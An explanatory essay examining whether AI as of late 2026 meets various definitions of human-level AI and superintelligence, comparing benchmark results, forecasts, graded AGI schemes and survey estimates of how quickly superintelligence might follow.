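Müller and Bostrom's definition from 2012-13 requires a machine that can carry out most professions as well as a typical person. Current systems easily have enough knowledge for this. Humanity's Last Exam consists of questions from nearly 1,000 experts that require graduate-level knowledge of subjects from physics to the humanities. According to the University of Sydney (2026), GPT-4o scored 2.7% in early 2025 and o1 scored 8%. Those scores were low partly because the organisers had rejected every question that a leading model could already answer. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. A typical person would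 score far lower, because hardly anyone has graduate-level knowledge of more than one or two of these subjects.

Carrying out a profession also means doing the work from start to finish, and people still do much of that work. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. But staff supervised that work. At RAND, language models drafted most of the text of Sarma and colleagues' review of AGI forecasts, while the researchers directed, checked and revised it. The published review still confused two definitions of HLMI. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) describes a study in which programmers with AI agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people had to review all the code.

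Most professions also involve physical work, where the strongest case for AI is driving. Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week, and the company found that they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But California barred them from freeways in November 2026, after several had entered a construction closure. Waymo's system can also only drive. Müller and Bostrom's definition describes one machine that can do most professions, so Waymo's driving can't be combined with a language model's office skills to meet it.

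General-purpose robots are less advanced. In a proof of concept, Google DeepMind had a humanoid pick and pack car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis put language models in control of a simulated humanoid, the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at ten tasks. These robots could not yet replace a typical cook, nurse or plumber. The 2012-13 definition is therefore unmet if "most professions" includes manual ones. If it means only desk professions and allows some supervision, a reasonable person could say that AI meets it now. Nobody has checked this profession by profession.

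The panel's definition of AGI leaves out physical work but sets a much higher standard, the 90th percentile of professionals. AI has passed that standard on some tasks. Chandra and colleagues reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Astra got 49 of 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics right, at an average cost of under $3 each. A typical calculation would take a world expert up to a day. If a day of that expert's time cost $400, the panel's limit of five times the human cost would be $2,000, several hundred times what the system cost. Progress has also been quick. The best model scored 11.6% on an earlier set of 71 unpublished physics problems, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, although the two sets may differ in difficulty.

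AI falls short on the definition's breadth clause, which requires the system to outperform these professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every non-physical occupation. Falling short in one occupation is enough to fail, and no model in Hong's tests did Epoch AI's work to an employee's standard. Even in software, an agent that finishes week-long tasks half the time is well short of outperforming a top professional on 90% of tasks.

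Reliability is another difficulty. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses, instead of declining to answer, when it can't answer a factual question correctly. In autumn 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. An accountant or lawyer who made up an answer more than half the time they didn't know one would not be near the 90th percentile. Argon shows that a low rate is possible, but a model can achieve one by declining whenever it is in doubt, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy. The panel's definition also requires one commercially available system to meet every clause. Argon's low rate therefore can't make up for Astra's high one, and the unreleased model with which OpenAI solved or advanced 372 mathematics problems doesn't count.

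Employment figures are a weaker test, because employers may take years to adopt a system that could already do the job. Still, a system that outperformed 90% of professionals at all office work, at an acceptable price, would probably have a visible effect on employment before long. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, and Goldman Sachs counted only 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI since May 2023. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. One would expect this if AI could do many of a junior employee's tasks but few whole jobs. Other causes may also contribute, since Statistics Canada found that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

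AI at the end of 2026 clearly does not meet the definition of full automation of labour or the AI Impacts definition of HLMI. Both include physical work, and both require machines to be better and cheaper than people without exception. The AI Impacts definition allows different machines to do different tasks, so Waymo's cars count towards it. But it is not met if there is even one ordinary task that no machine can do as well as a person, and the robot trials suggest that there are many.

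Some abilities have no good test. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) find large gaps in the existing tests of learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). They also warn that many good tests are public, so models may have seen the answers in training. A new employee uses all four abilities in the first week, so the gaps in testing them may explain why high test scores have been a poor guide to how well AI does a job.

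### The argument that AGI is already here

The best-known argument that human-level AI has arrived is a comment in *Nature* from February 2026 by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, four academics at the University of California San Diego. Johnson, who wrote the university's account of it, gives enough detail to set out the argument as four steps:

1. General intelligence means ability in many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with strong performance in each and not just a superficial acquaintance.
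2. It does not require perfection, mastery of everything, a human-like mind or superhuman ability, because no individual person has all of these and we still call people intelligent.
3. We judge people's intelligence from what they do, through evidence that becomes more and more demanding. The lowest tier is ordinary conversation, the next is expert work such as olympiad problems, and the highest is revolutionary discovery. Language models had reached the first two.
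4. So if individual people have general intelligence, current language models have it too.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reject the first step as a redefinition. They say that AGI originally meant robust competence in unfamiliar situations, and that the definitions based on economically useful work came later. But both senses are old. According to Burnell and colleagues, the physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997 for systems that could be used almost anywhere an operation would otherwise need human intelligence, which is close to the work-based definitions. Shane Legg coined it again in 2001, without knowing of Gubrud's paper, for a book that emphasized learning to solve new problems.

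Much of the second step seems right. A standard that allowed no mistakes would disqualify every human. Chen and his colleagues also argue that a system needs no body, and point to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Hawking is a good example of intelligence without movement, but his case doesn't show that a system without a body could meet the survey definitions, because a person who cannot move cannot do the work of most professions either.

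They treat false statements by language models in the same way, since people also have false memories and biases. Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that the models' errors are of a different kind. In an experiment on judging the reliability of news sources, people lowered their confidence or withheld judgement when the evidence was thin, while the models gave confident verdicts even when the researchers had flagged the uncertainty. That was a fair point about the models of 2025, but the range from 4% to 59% in the newer tests suggests that overconfidence varies a great deal between models and isn't inherent to the technology.

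The dispute about the third step has changed most since February. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that success on benchmarks is weak evidence of flexibility, because developers train their models on similar material. They also discounted AI's solutions to open problems in mathematics, because some of those problems had stayed open only for lack of people trying them. AI has since resolved the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, which many of the best mathematicians had tried, so this objection no longer holds. These results arguably put AI in the highest of the three tiers, though only in mathematics.

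Their economic evidence is also dated. It includes 2023 studies of how many workplace tasks AI could do, and the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu's figure is a forecast, so it can't show what AI was unable to do in 2026.

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can increase with enough training data, whereas intelligence is how efficiently a system picks up new skills (*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, 2026). He designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test this with problems that people find easy. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private set (Aguilera Briones, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, 2026). By October 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected the year's best score on the second version to be about 96.5%. The two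 figures come from different conditions, but AI has clearly closed most of a gap that was meant to show the limits of trained skill. Developers may have done this by training on similar puzzles.

The pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci objects to judging people and machines by the same evidence. In his published reply, *AI and the human mind* (2026), he argues that nobody fully understands how human thought arises, but engineers built language models to predict tokens, and this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do without assuming any intelligence. The argument seems to prove too much, because people would still be intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained human thought completely. Knowing that a model predicts tokens also doesn't explain how it proves a theorem, and Bergen says researchers still have no detailed account of how such abilities emerged.

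Others think the question is badly put. *Turing cycles*, a blog post from February 2026, describes human-level intelligence as a miscellaneous collection of abilities, so AI has reached it in one sense but not in another. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, argue that human intelligence is social and collective, so comparing AI with a single person is misleading. Aguilera Briones tested how much the answer depends on the definition by checking one claim, that current systems are AGI because they outdo a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against five families of definition. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. The economic family was inconclusive because there was no evidence on whether AI could replace workers. The result is more an illustration than a measurement, because Aguilera Briones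 did the scoring alone and used sources from 2024 and 2025.

Even if Chen and his colleagues are right, that would not show whether any of the forecasts was correct, because they consider reliability, cost, autonomy and physical work inessential to intelligence, and the survey definitions include most of these.

### Graded schemes

Several groups have replaced the yes-or-no question with a scale. "Levels of AGI", which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, separates how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it covers. Its five levels compare a system with people who have the relevant skill:

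- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

Morris and colleagues rated the general chatbots of 2023 as Emerging AGI, and no public system had reached Competent AGI. Some models were already Competent at narrow tasks such as writing short essays. By late 2026 the best systems outperform the median professional at many non-physical tasks, so it is easy to argue that they are Competent AGI, but hard to prove because the scheme requires a "wide range" of tasks without listing them. The panel's definition of AGI corresponds roughly to the Expert level.

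*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It lists ten abilities, taken from the theory behind most modern intelligence tests. Each is worth ten points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
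| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The project's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, so no system from the past year has an official score. The rise from 27 to 57 is also a poor basis for predicting when a system will reach 100, because progress was uneven. The score for reasoning about new problems rose by seven points, while the scores for speed and for both kinds of long-term memory did not rise.

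Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights, because a system that got 90% for speed would earn nine points even if it remembered nothing between sessions. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) likewise argues that a severe weakness should pull down the whole score. One simple way to do this is to take the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. GPT-5 then scores 0% because it got zero for storing memories, but raising that score to one point out of ten would lift the result to 49%. The geometric mean therefore exaggerates the first small gain in a missing ability, although an ordinary average penalizes the gap too little.

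Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score doesn't predict automation, and they leave out physical skills. The score also can't settle any of the survey forecasts, and it hasn't settled the argument among the paper's co-authors, who include Marcus. Forrester complains that Marcus, after helping to write this definition, turned to ten requirements from a bet, several of which sound more like superintelligence.

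Burnell and colleagues propose giving people and AI systems the same private tasks under the same conditions, then reporting what percentage of the people each system beats at each of ten faculties. The people would be a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. This is a much lower standard than the panel's 90th-percentile professional, and a system could easily meet it without being fit to replace anyone. So far the group has published only made-up profiles to show how the results would look.

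### Why the abilities are so uneven

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. No healthy adult has a profile like that. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists speak of general intelligence. We can safely assume that a person who can prove a new theorem can also remember what happened yesterday.

That assumption fails for AI because its abilities come from different sources. A model gets its facts and language from text, and much of its skill at mathematics and programming from reinforcement learning. Neither process lets it keep learning after training. Its parameters usually stay fixed once it is in use, so whatever it picks up in a conversation is lost unless other software stores it as text and adds it to a later prompt. Physical skill requires practice on robots or in simulation, and both are slower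 and more expensive than training on text.

A system can surpass every living mathematician at some problems before it can replace an average administrator, because an ordinary job consists of many different duties. Suppose a job has 20 duties and a system handles each one properly 95% of the time. If the failures are independent and nobody corrects them, the system gets through all 20 without a failure only 36% of the time (0.95^20). Even if it were the best in the world at one duty and never failed at it, that figure would rise only to 38%. An office worker may be slower and less knowledgeable at every duty, but notices when something has gone wrong and asks a colleague.

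The unevenness also makes any list of AI's weaknesses go out of date quickly. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, written before the autumn's results, lists original research and running a company among the skills at which AI was still weaker than experts. AI is no longer weaker than experts at original research in mathematics, but nothing published since then suggests that it can run a company.

### How forecasting platforms decide

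A prediction market or forecasting site has to turn the definition into a rule that somebody can apply. Metaculus has two main questions, both unresolved. The easier one, about "weakly general" AI, requires a single system that can pass a Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam, solve a language puzzle and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. According to Blockchain News, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, said in February 2026 that AI had passed all the tests except the Atari game. He was counting results from different models, but the question requires one system to pass them all.

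In October 2026 the forecast for that question was September 2027, with a likely range that began on 23 September 2026. That date had already passed, so forecasters were giving some weight to the possibility that a suitable system existed but nobody had yet demonstrated it. Such a delay is quite likely, because few developers have a commercial reason to test a language model on a video game from 1984.

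The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, includes assembling a model car. Its median forecast in early December 2026 was 15 April 2030, seven months earlier than in October and about three years earlier than in February. Manifold's question of the same name copies the terms but has shown an expected year of 2036. Part of the gap may arise because Manifold shows an average over dates as late as 2100, and a few very late dates raise an average much more than a median.

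Other forecasting questions depend on what a company or panel says. The Information reported that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing within the next year that it had developed AGI. A company could announce AGI too soon, or avoid doing so for legal or commercial reasons, so a market like this measures the company's behaviour at least as much as its technology. Metaculus resolved a similar question as "No" when OpenAI did not claim GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of its release. The expert panel's forecast likewise depends on the panellists' own verdict.

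Some forecasts can't be resolved. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, made nine predictions in October 2026, the last of which was "AGI 2027". Lee points out that this one doesn't define AGI, while the other eight describe events one could look for. Benaich normally grades his predictions in public (two of the previous year's ten were right, five partly right and three wrong). To grade this one at the end of 2027, he will have to choose a definition, and by then his choice will largely determine the grade.

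### Which forecasts were right under each reading

| If human-level AI means | It arrived | Too early | Right so far | Too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General intelligence, as Chen and his colleagues use the term | By early 2026 | Simon (1985), Moravec (2010) | Altman (by January 2029) | Hassabis (2030-35) and every survey median |
| Most desk professions, with some supervision | About 2026 | Simon, Moravec | Amodei (2026 or 2027), Altman | Medians for the 2012-13 definition (2039 to 2065) |
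| The expert panel's AGI | Not yet | Simon, Moravec, Musk (2025) | None | None |
| Full automation of labour, or HLMI in the AI Impacts surveys | Not yet | Simon, Moravec, Musk | None | None |

The top row is the least fair test of the forecasters, because almost none of them were predicting what Chen and his colleagues describe. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey, for example, gave a 50% date of 2047 for machines that can do every task. It would be unfair to call that date 21 years too late because language models are now intelligent in some other sense, which the survey didn't ask about. Under the definition the respondents were given, their forecast is still unresolved, as is the panel's forecast of 2050. Amodei's prediction covers the period up to the end of 2027.

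The second row is more interesting because it uses a definition that two surveys actually used, read as generously as possible. On that reading, the AI researchers in Walsh's survey were 35 years too late with their median of 2061, and the roboticists were 39 years too late with 2065. Müller and Bostrom's respondents were 14 years too late with a median of 2040, but they also gave a 10% chance by 2022. A straight line between those two forecasts puts the chance by 2026 at about 19%, so the miss is smaller than it sounds. Walsh's non-experts came closest, by one year, with a median of 2039, which he had thought too early.

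## How superintelligence differs from human-level AI

Survey respondents estimated when machines would be able to do human work. Other writers have been more interested in machines that would do it far better than any person. They disagree about how much better a machine would have to be to count as superintelligent, and about whether thinking at an ordinary human level but much faster would be enough.

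### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument has four steps:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses people at every intellectual activity, so it could design better machines than people can.
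3. Those machines could design better ones in turn, which would produce an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.
4. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's argument works well for one generation. If people built the first such machine, and it can design a better machine than people could ever build, then it can design one better than itself. But the second machine has to improve on a design that was already beyond human ability, and Good gave no reason why each new machine must succeed.

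Good also had to explain why anyone would go beyond human level. B. V. Bowden, a British scientist, said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that doubling the cost could make it ultraintelligent. He did not show how he got this figure.

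Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist by 2000 did not come true, and as of 2026 no system surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity. But he expected the machine to be a vast artificial neural network that would learn from positive and negative reinforcement and handle ordinary language with ease, which roughly describes today's leading systems.

### Vinge's date range

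In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because computer hardware had improved steadily. Charles Platt, the writer behind Platt's Law, had pointed out that enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. So that his date would not keep receding, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

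The range ends in four years. It may be hard to judge whether the forecast was right, because Vinge also counted computer networks together with their users, people closely linked to computers, and biologically enhanced brains. Someone could argue that a good scientist with a language model already qualifies. Vinge also required less than Good did, since an intelligence only had to be greater than human, not far greater.

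Vinge distinguished two types of superhuman mind. A "weakly superhuman" mind is a human-equivalent mind that runs faster. "Strong superhumanity" is a difference in kind, which he found hard to describe. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence was only about the weak type.

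### Chalmers's three levels

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's argument into explicit premises. He used three levels:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average person.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers's premises are that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. Each premise assumes that nothing intervenes, such as a war or a decision to stop. Chalmers thought these periods were conservative. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, but he thought it was more likely than not before 2100.

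The step from human-level AI to AI above human level (AI+) depends on how developers reach human-level AI. Making a brain emulation more accurate would not make it more intelligent, so this method might not go beyond human level. Chalmers thought machine learning would be much easier to extend, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Present systems come from machine learning, and developers have kept extending it, so the premise that human-level AI will lead to AI+ looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

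Good's argument had a gap at the step from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers filled it with his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, a figure he used as an example. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the 49th generation passes that level (1.1^49 ≈ 107). But if the gains start at 10% and halve with each generation, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point. Both series begin with the same AI+, so reaching AI+ does not by itself show that an explosion will follow.

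### Bostrom's definitions and three forms

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including wisdom and social skills. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one person can. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. He argued that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century, so this forecast is also still open.

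In his 2014 book, Bostrom later defined superintelligence as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains", a definition that Müller and Bostrom quote. The book also divides superintelligence into three forms. The table is based on the EA Forum entries *Speed superintelligence*, *Collective superintelligence* and *Quality superintelligence*, and on *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the book's chapter on these forms.

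| Form | What it is | What it is especially good at |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A system that does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster | Anything a person could do with enough time |
| Collective | Many smaller intellects that together far outperform every existing cognitive system in many general domains | Work that divides into parts |
| Quality | A system at least as fast as a human mind and much more intelligent in kind | Problems that people can't solve in practice |

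Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) reverses part of the 1998 position by including a collective form. Bostrom imagined an organisation of very efficiently coordinated knowledge workers, which would count as a superintelligence if it was capable enough, even if it was so unwise that it destroyed itself. He thought any of the three forms could eventually create the others, so they differ mainly in what they can do at the start.

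Superintelligence also covers a wide range of ability. *Superintelligence 6*, the group's guide to the next chapter, describes a point in Bostrom's model where a single system is as capable as all of human civilisation, and places "strong superintelligence" beyond that point.

### Four hard cases

A machine that is vastly better than everyone at everything would be superintelligent under all the definitions. They differ on whether a machine with only some of these advantages would qualify.

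| System | Good | Vinge | Chalmers | Bostrom (2014) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human-level mind running 10,000 times faster | Probably not ultraintelligent | Weakly superhuman | AI, but not AI+ on speed alone | Speed superintelligence |
| A million coordinated copies of an average professional | Unclear | Possibly superhuman | Unclear | Collective superintelligence only if far beyond existing organisations |
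| A system beyond every mathematician that can't run a shop | Not ultraintelligent | Unclear | Depends on the measure of intelligence | Not superintelligent |
| A system slightly better than the best person at everything | Not ultraintelligent | Superhuman | AI+ | Not superintelligent |

The sharpest disagreement is over whether speed alone makes a mind more intelligent. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reprints a passage in which Bostrom describes a mind that runs ten thousand times faster than a brain. It could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Chalmers, however, assumed that speed and intelligence are separate, so making a mind faster would not by itself make it more intelligent. The AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) also found speed hard to relate to intelligence, because engineers can always add speed by running machines in parallel,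 while recognising patterns depends on efficient retrieval from memory.

People disagree about whether a much faster human-level mind would be superintelligent because they are measuring different things. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, and a mind with a career's worth of time each working day would far outperform any person at most tasks with a deadline. It could also gain a great deal of skill by studying every profession in turn. But an average mathematics student might never find certain proofs, even in a thousand years, so the fast mind may not be superintelligent at tasks where people lack insight rather than time.

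A million copies of a human-level AI would not surpass every existing system by numbers alone, because some armies and companies already have about a million people. The copies would have to coordinate much better than people do. Bostrom thought a "copy clan", a group of identical programs with a common goal, could do this because its members would not work against one another. But he also thought a loosely connected group might fail at problems whose parts depend on one another in complicated ways, if nobody can check the steps separately.

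The history of science gives another reason to doubt that a million average minds could add much. One member of the reading group compared lists of important advances and estimated that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. If so, adding researchers achieved very little. The estimate is informal, and what counts as an important advance is a matter of opinion. Others in the group replied that the easy discoveries had gone, so each later advance took more effort. Either explanation would limit the gain from adding more average minds.

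Of the four, the brilliant mathematician that can't run a shop is closest to present AI, which is far better at some tasks than at others. It clearly fails Bostrom's definition, because running a shop takes skills that matter in many domains, such as planning, dealing with people and noticing when something has gone wrong. It could still begin an intelligence explosion, since Chalmers noted that a system with low overall intelligence could do so if it could design better systems. A machine excellent at programming and AI research might therefore lead to superintelligence before anyone built one that met a survey definition of human-level AI.

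Whether a system counts as superintelligent depends on words like "greatly" and on which humans it is compared with. Good, Chalmers and Bostrom would all say that a system slightly better than the best person in each domain falls short, although it would be far ahead of any one person in virtually all domains, because nobody is the best at everything. The world's leading surgeon, for example, would be slightly worse than the system at surgery and far worse at law, physics and chess. Bostrom's 2014 wording, "the cognitive performance of humans", could refer to individuals or to the best specialist in each domain, while "the best human brains" in his 1998 definition points to the specialists.

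### Whether human level is a narrow band

Many who expect superintelligence soon after human-level AI think AI will not stay near human level for long. Nick Bostrom has remarked that a dumb person and a clever one have "nearly indistinguishable minds" from a less human point of view (*All quotes from Nick Bostrom's*, organism.earth). People have similar brains, and nearly all learn a language, which no mouse can do. On a scale from mice to the best possible machine, the whole human range may be very short, so a steadily improving AI would cross it quickly.

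There is no obvious reason for AI to stop at human level. Bostrom suggested that humans are the stupidest species capable of starting a technological civilisation, because we began one as soon as we were able to. The reading group's guide lists the advantages he saw in machines over brains, including components ten million times faster than neurons and signals that travel about two million times faster. Developers can also edit a program, run it on more hardware, and copy it with all its skills, whereas every human professional has to train from the beginning. Copies of a program that only equalled a good engineer could therefore do the work of a large engineering department, and do it faster, without any improvement in the program's thinking.

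The narrow range of human intelligence makes the step from AI to AI+ short, but people often infer more from it than it supports. A rapid step to superintelligence (AI++) also requires progress to accelerate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mouse scores 0 on some scale, an average person 95 and the cleverest person 100. An AI that gains ten points a year passes from average to cleverest in six months. By Chalmers's definition, superintelligence must be as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse, so it begins at 200. At the same pace, the AI would take another ten years to reach it.

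Progress in mathematics has so far fitted fairly well with the view that human ability spans a narrow range, which AI would cross quickly. Within about five years, AI went from failing most school contest problems to solving some problems that the world's best mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. But AI has not crossed the human range in the same way in physical work or in running a business.

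This unevenness is the basis of the first main objection, that intelligence may not be a single scale. Müller and Bostrom acknowledged when they designed their survey that it is unclear whether intelligence can be compared along one dimension. If it can't, AI has many separate bands to cross, and it may enter and leave them years apart. The width of a band also depends on what is measured. Good cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world. Measured by results, the gap between Keynes and an average economist is very large, even if their brains were similar.

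Chalmers answered this objection without assuming a single scale of intelligence. His argument needs only one ability, such as programming, that helps a system build others with more of it, and a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first. An explosion would then affect whatever abilities are linked to programming. He accepted that abilities linked in people may not be linked in machines. The objection therefore doesn't rule out an explosion, but it makes it much less certain that one would produce superintelligence in virtually every domain.

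A second objection is that some tasks have a ceiling on performance. People can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, and on many ordinary tasks, such as adding up a bill, a machine can do little better than a careful person except in speed and cost. Chance also limits performance. If an event truly has a 30% probability, even the best possible forecaster can expect a Brier score no lower than 0.21 on it. Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains" allows for some of these exceptions, and the open-ended domains that worry or excite people most, such as science and strategy, have no known ceiling near human level.

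The third objection is that much knowledge comes from experiments, and faster thinking cannot hurry them. *Superintelligence 5* includes a reader's example of drug trials, in which doctors have to follow patients for years to see the effects. To a mind running ten thousand times faster than a brain, a one-hour experiment would seem to last almost fourteen months. The general limit is simple to calculate. If a share *w* of a project is unavoidable waiting and thinking becomes *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by:

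$$\frac{1}{w+(1-w)/s}$$

If a ten-year project includes two years of waiting, the share spent waiting, *w*, is 0.2. Thinking ten thousand times faster cuts the other eight years to about seven hours, but the waiting still takes two years, so the whole project goes only five times faster.

A superintelligence could reduce *w* by choosing better experiments, running many at once, simulating them, or learning more from old data. None of this helps when the only way to find out whether a drug is safe after ten years is to wait ten years. The objection is therefore much stronger for medicine than for mathematics and programming, where AI is already strongest. It has little force in those fields because mathematics needs no experiments and much programming needs only quick ones.

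### Where the surveys blur the line

The 2012-13 definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is clearly distinct from superintelligence, because a machine can match a typical worker in most professions without surpassing anyone. The AI Impacts definition is much closer to superintelligence. Machines that do every task better than human workers must do mathematical research better than mathematicians and design AI better than its current designers. If "workers" includes the best ones, these machines are at least as capable as the system in the fourth hard case, although the definition allows different machines to do different tasks.

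Machines that met the strict definition of HLMI, outperforming people at every task, would probably be well beyond human level overall. AI improves unevenly, so by the time machines overtook people at the last task, they would have been ahead at most others for years and might be far ahead at many. They could therefore already greatly exceed people in most domains. The last tasks might be manual ones, which don't count against superintelligence because Bostrom's definition concerns only cognitive performance.

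Both survey teams treated superintelligence as a later stage than human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions, and Grace and colleagues asked about machines vastly better than humans at all tasks. But the two teams defined human-level AI differently. Machines that only just met the AI Impacts definition of HLMI might already be superintelligent by Müller and Bostrom's wording, which covers only "most professions". The 2023 survey's date of 2047 for HLMI may therefore be closer to a forecast of superintelligence than the term suggests. Respondents to the two surveys also estimated different gaps when they said how soon superintelligence would follow.

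## How long the step from human level to superintelligence may take

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and estimates of its length range from a few months to many decades. The long estimates come mainly from surveys, while the short ones come from models in which AI takes over the work of AI researchers.

### What researchers answered

In their 2012-13 survey, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point. They defined HLMI as a machine able to carry out most professions as well as a typical person. Respondents then gave the probability that a machine greatly surpassing every human in most professions would follow within two years, and within thirty.

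| Group | Median, within 2 years | Median, within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| People at the conferences on artificial general intelligence | 15% | 90% |
| People at the conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 10% | 60% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 5% | 50% |
| All | 10% | 75% |

Müller and Bostrom concluded that experts expect superintelligence less than thirty years after HLMI. The overall median supports this, but the most-cited authors put the chance of it happening within that time at only 50%. The overall median is higher in large part because respondents from the general-AI conferences were the largest group and by far the most confident.

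Someone with no theory of takeoff could have given nearly the same answers by assuming that, once HLMI exists, superintelligence has the same chance of arriving each year until it does. A 10% chance within the first two years then implies a 79% chance within thirty (1 − 0.9^15), close to the median of 75%. These medians therefore give little sign that respondents expected progress to explode or to stall.

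AI Impacts set a higher bar for both human-level AI and superintelligence. It asked respondents to assume that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then estimate how likely AI was to become vastly better than humans after that. They also estimated how likely global technological progress was to speed up dramatically. Another group judged the argument for an intelligence explosion, according to which each improvement speeds up the next once AI does nearly all research and development, and within five years technology could be advancing more than ten times as fast. Grace and colleagues give the median answers from three surveys.

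| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years of HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Explosive technological progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress within 30 years of HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The explosion argument is broadly correct | 41-60% | 41-60% | 41-60% |

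Individual answers varied widely around these medians. Grace and colleagues reported that in 2016 the middle half of respondents gave a 1% to 25% chance of vastly better AI within two years of human-level AI, and a 5% to 50% chance of explosive technological progress. Respondents could reasonably think explosive progress likelier than vastly better AI, because a huge number of machines only slightly better than people could greatly speed up technology.

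Between 2022 and 2023, respondents brought their forecast for HLMI forward by 13 years, yet their medians for what would happen afterwards stayed exactly the same. This is strange, because someone who had just learned that AI was advancing faster than expected might also shorten their estimate for the next step. Perhaps the respondents saw the two questions as unrelated. It seems more likely that few had a worked-out view of takeoff and that most chose a round number that sounded cautious.

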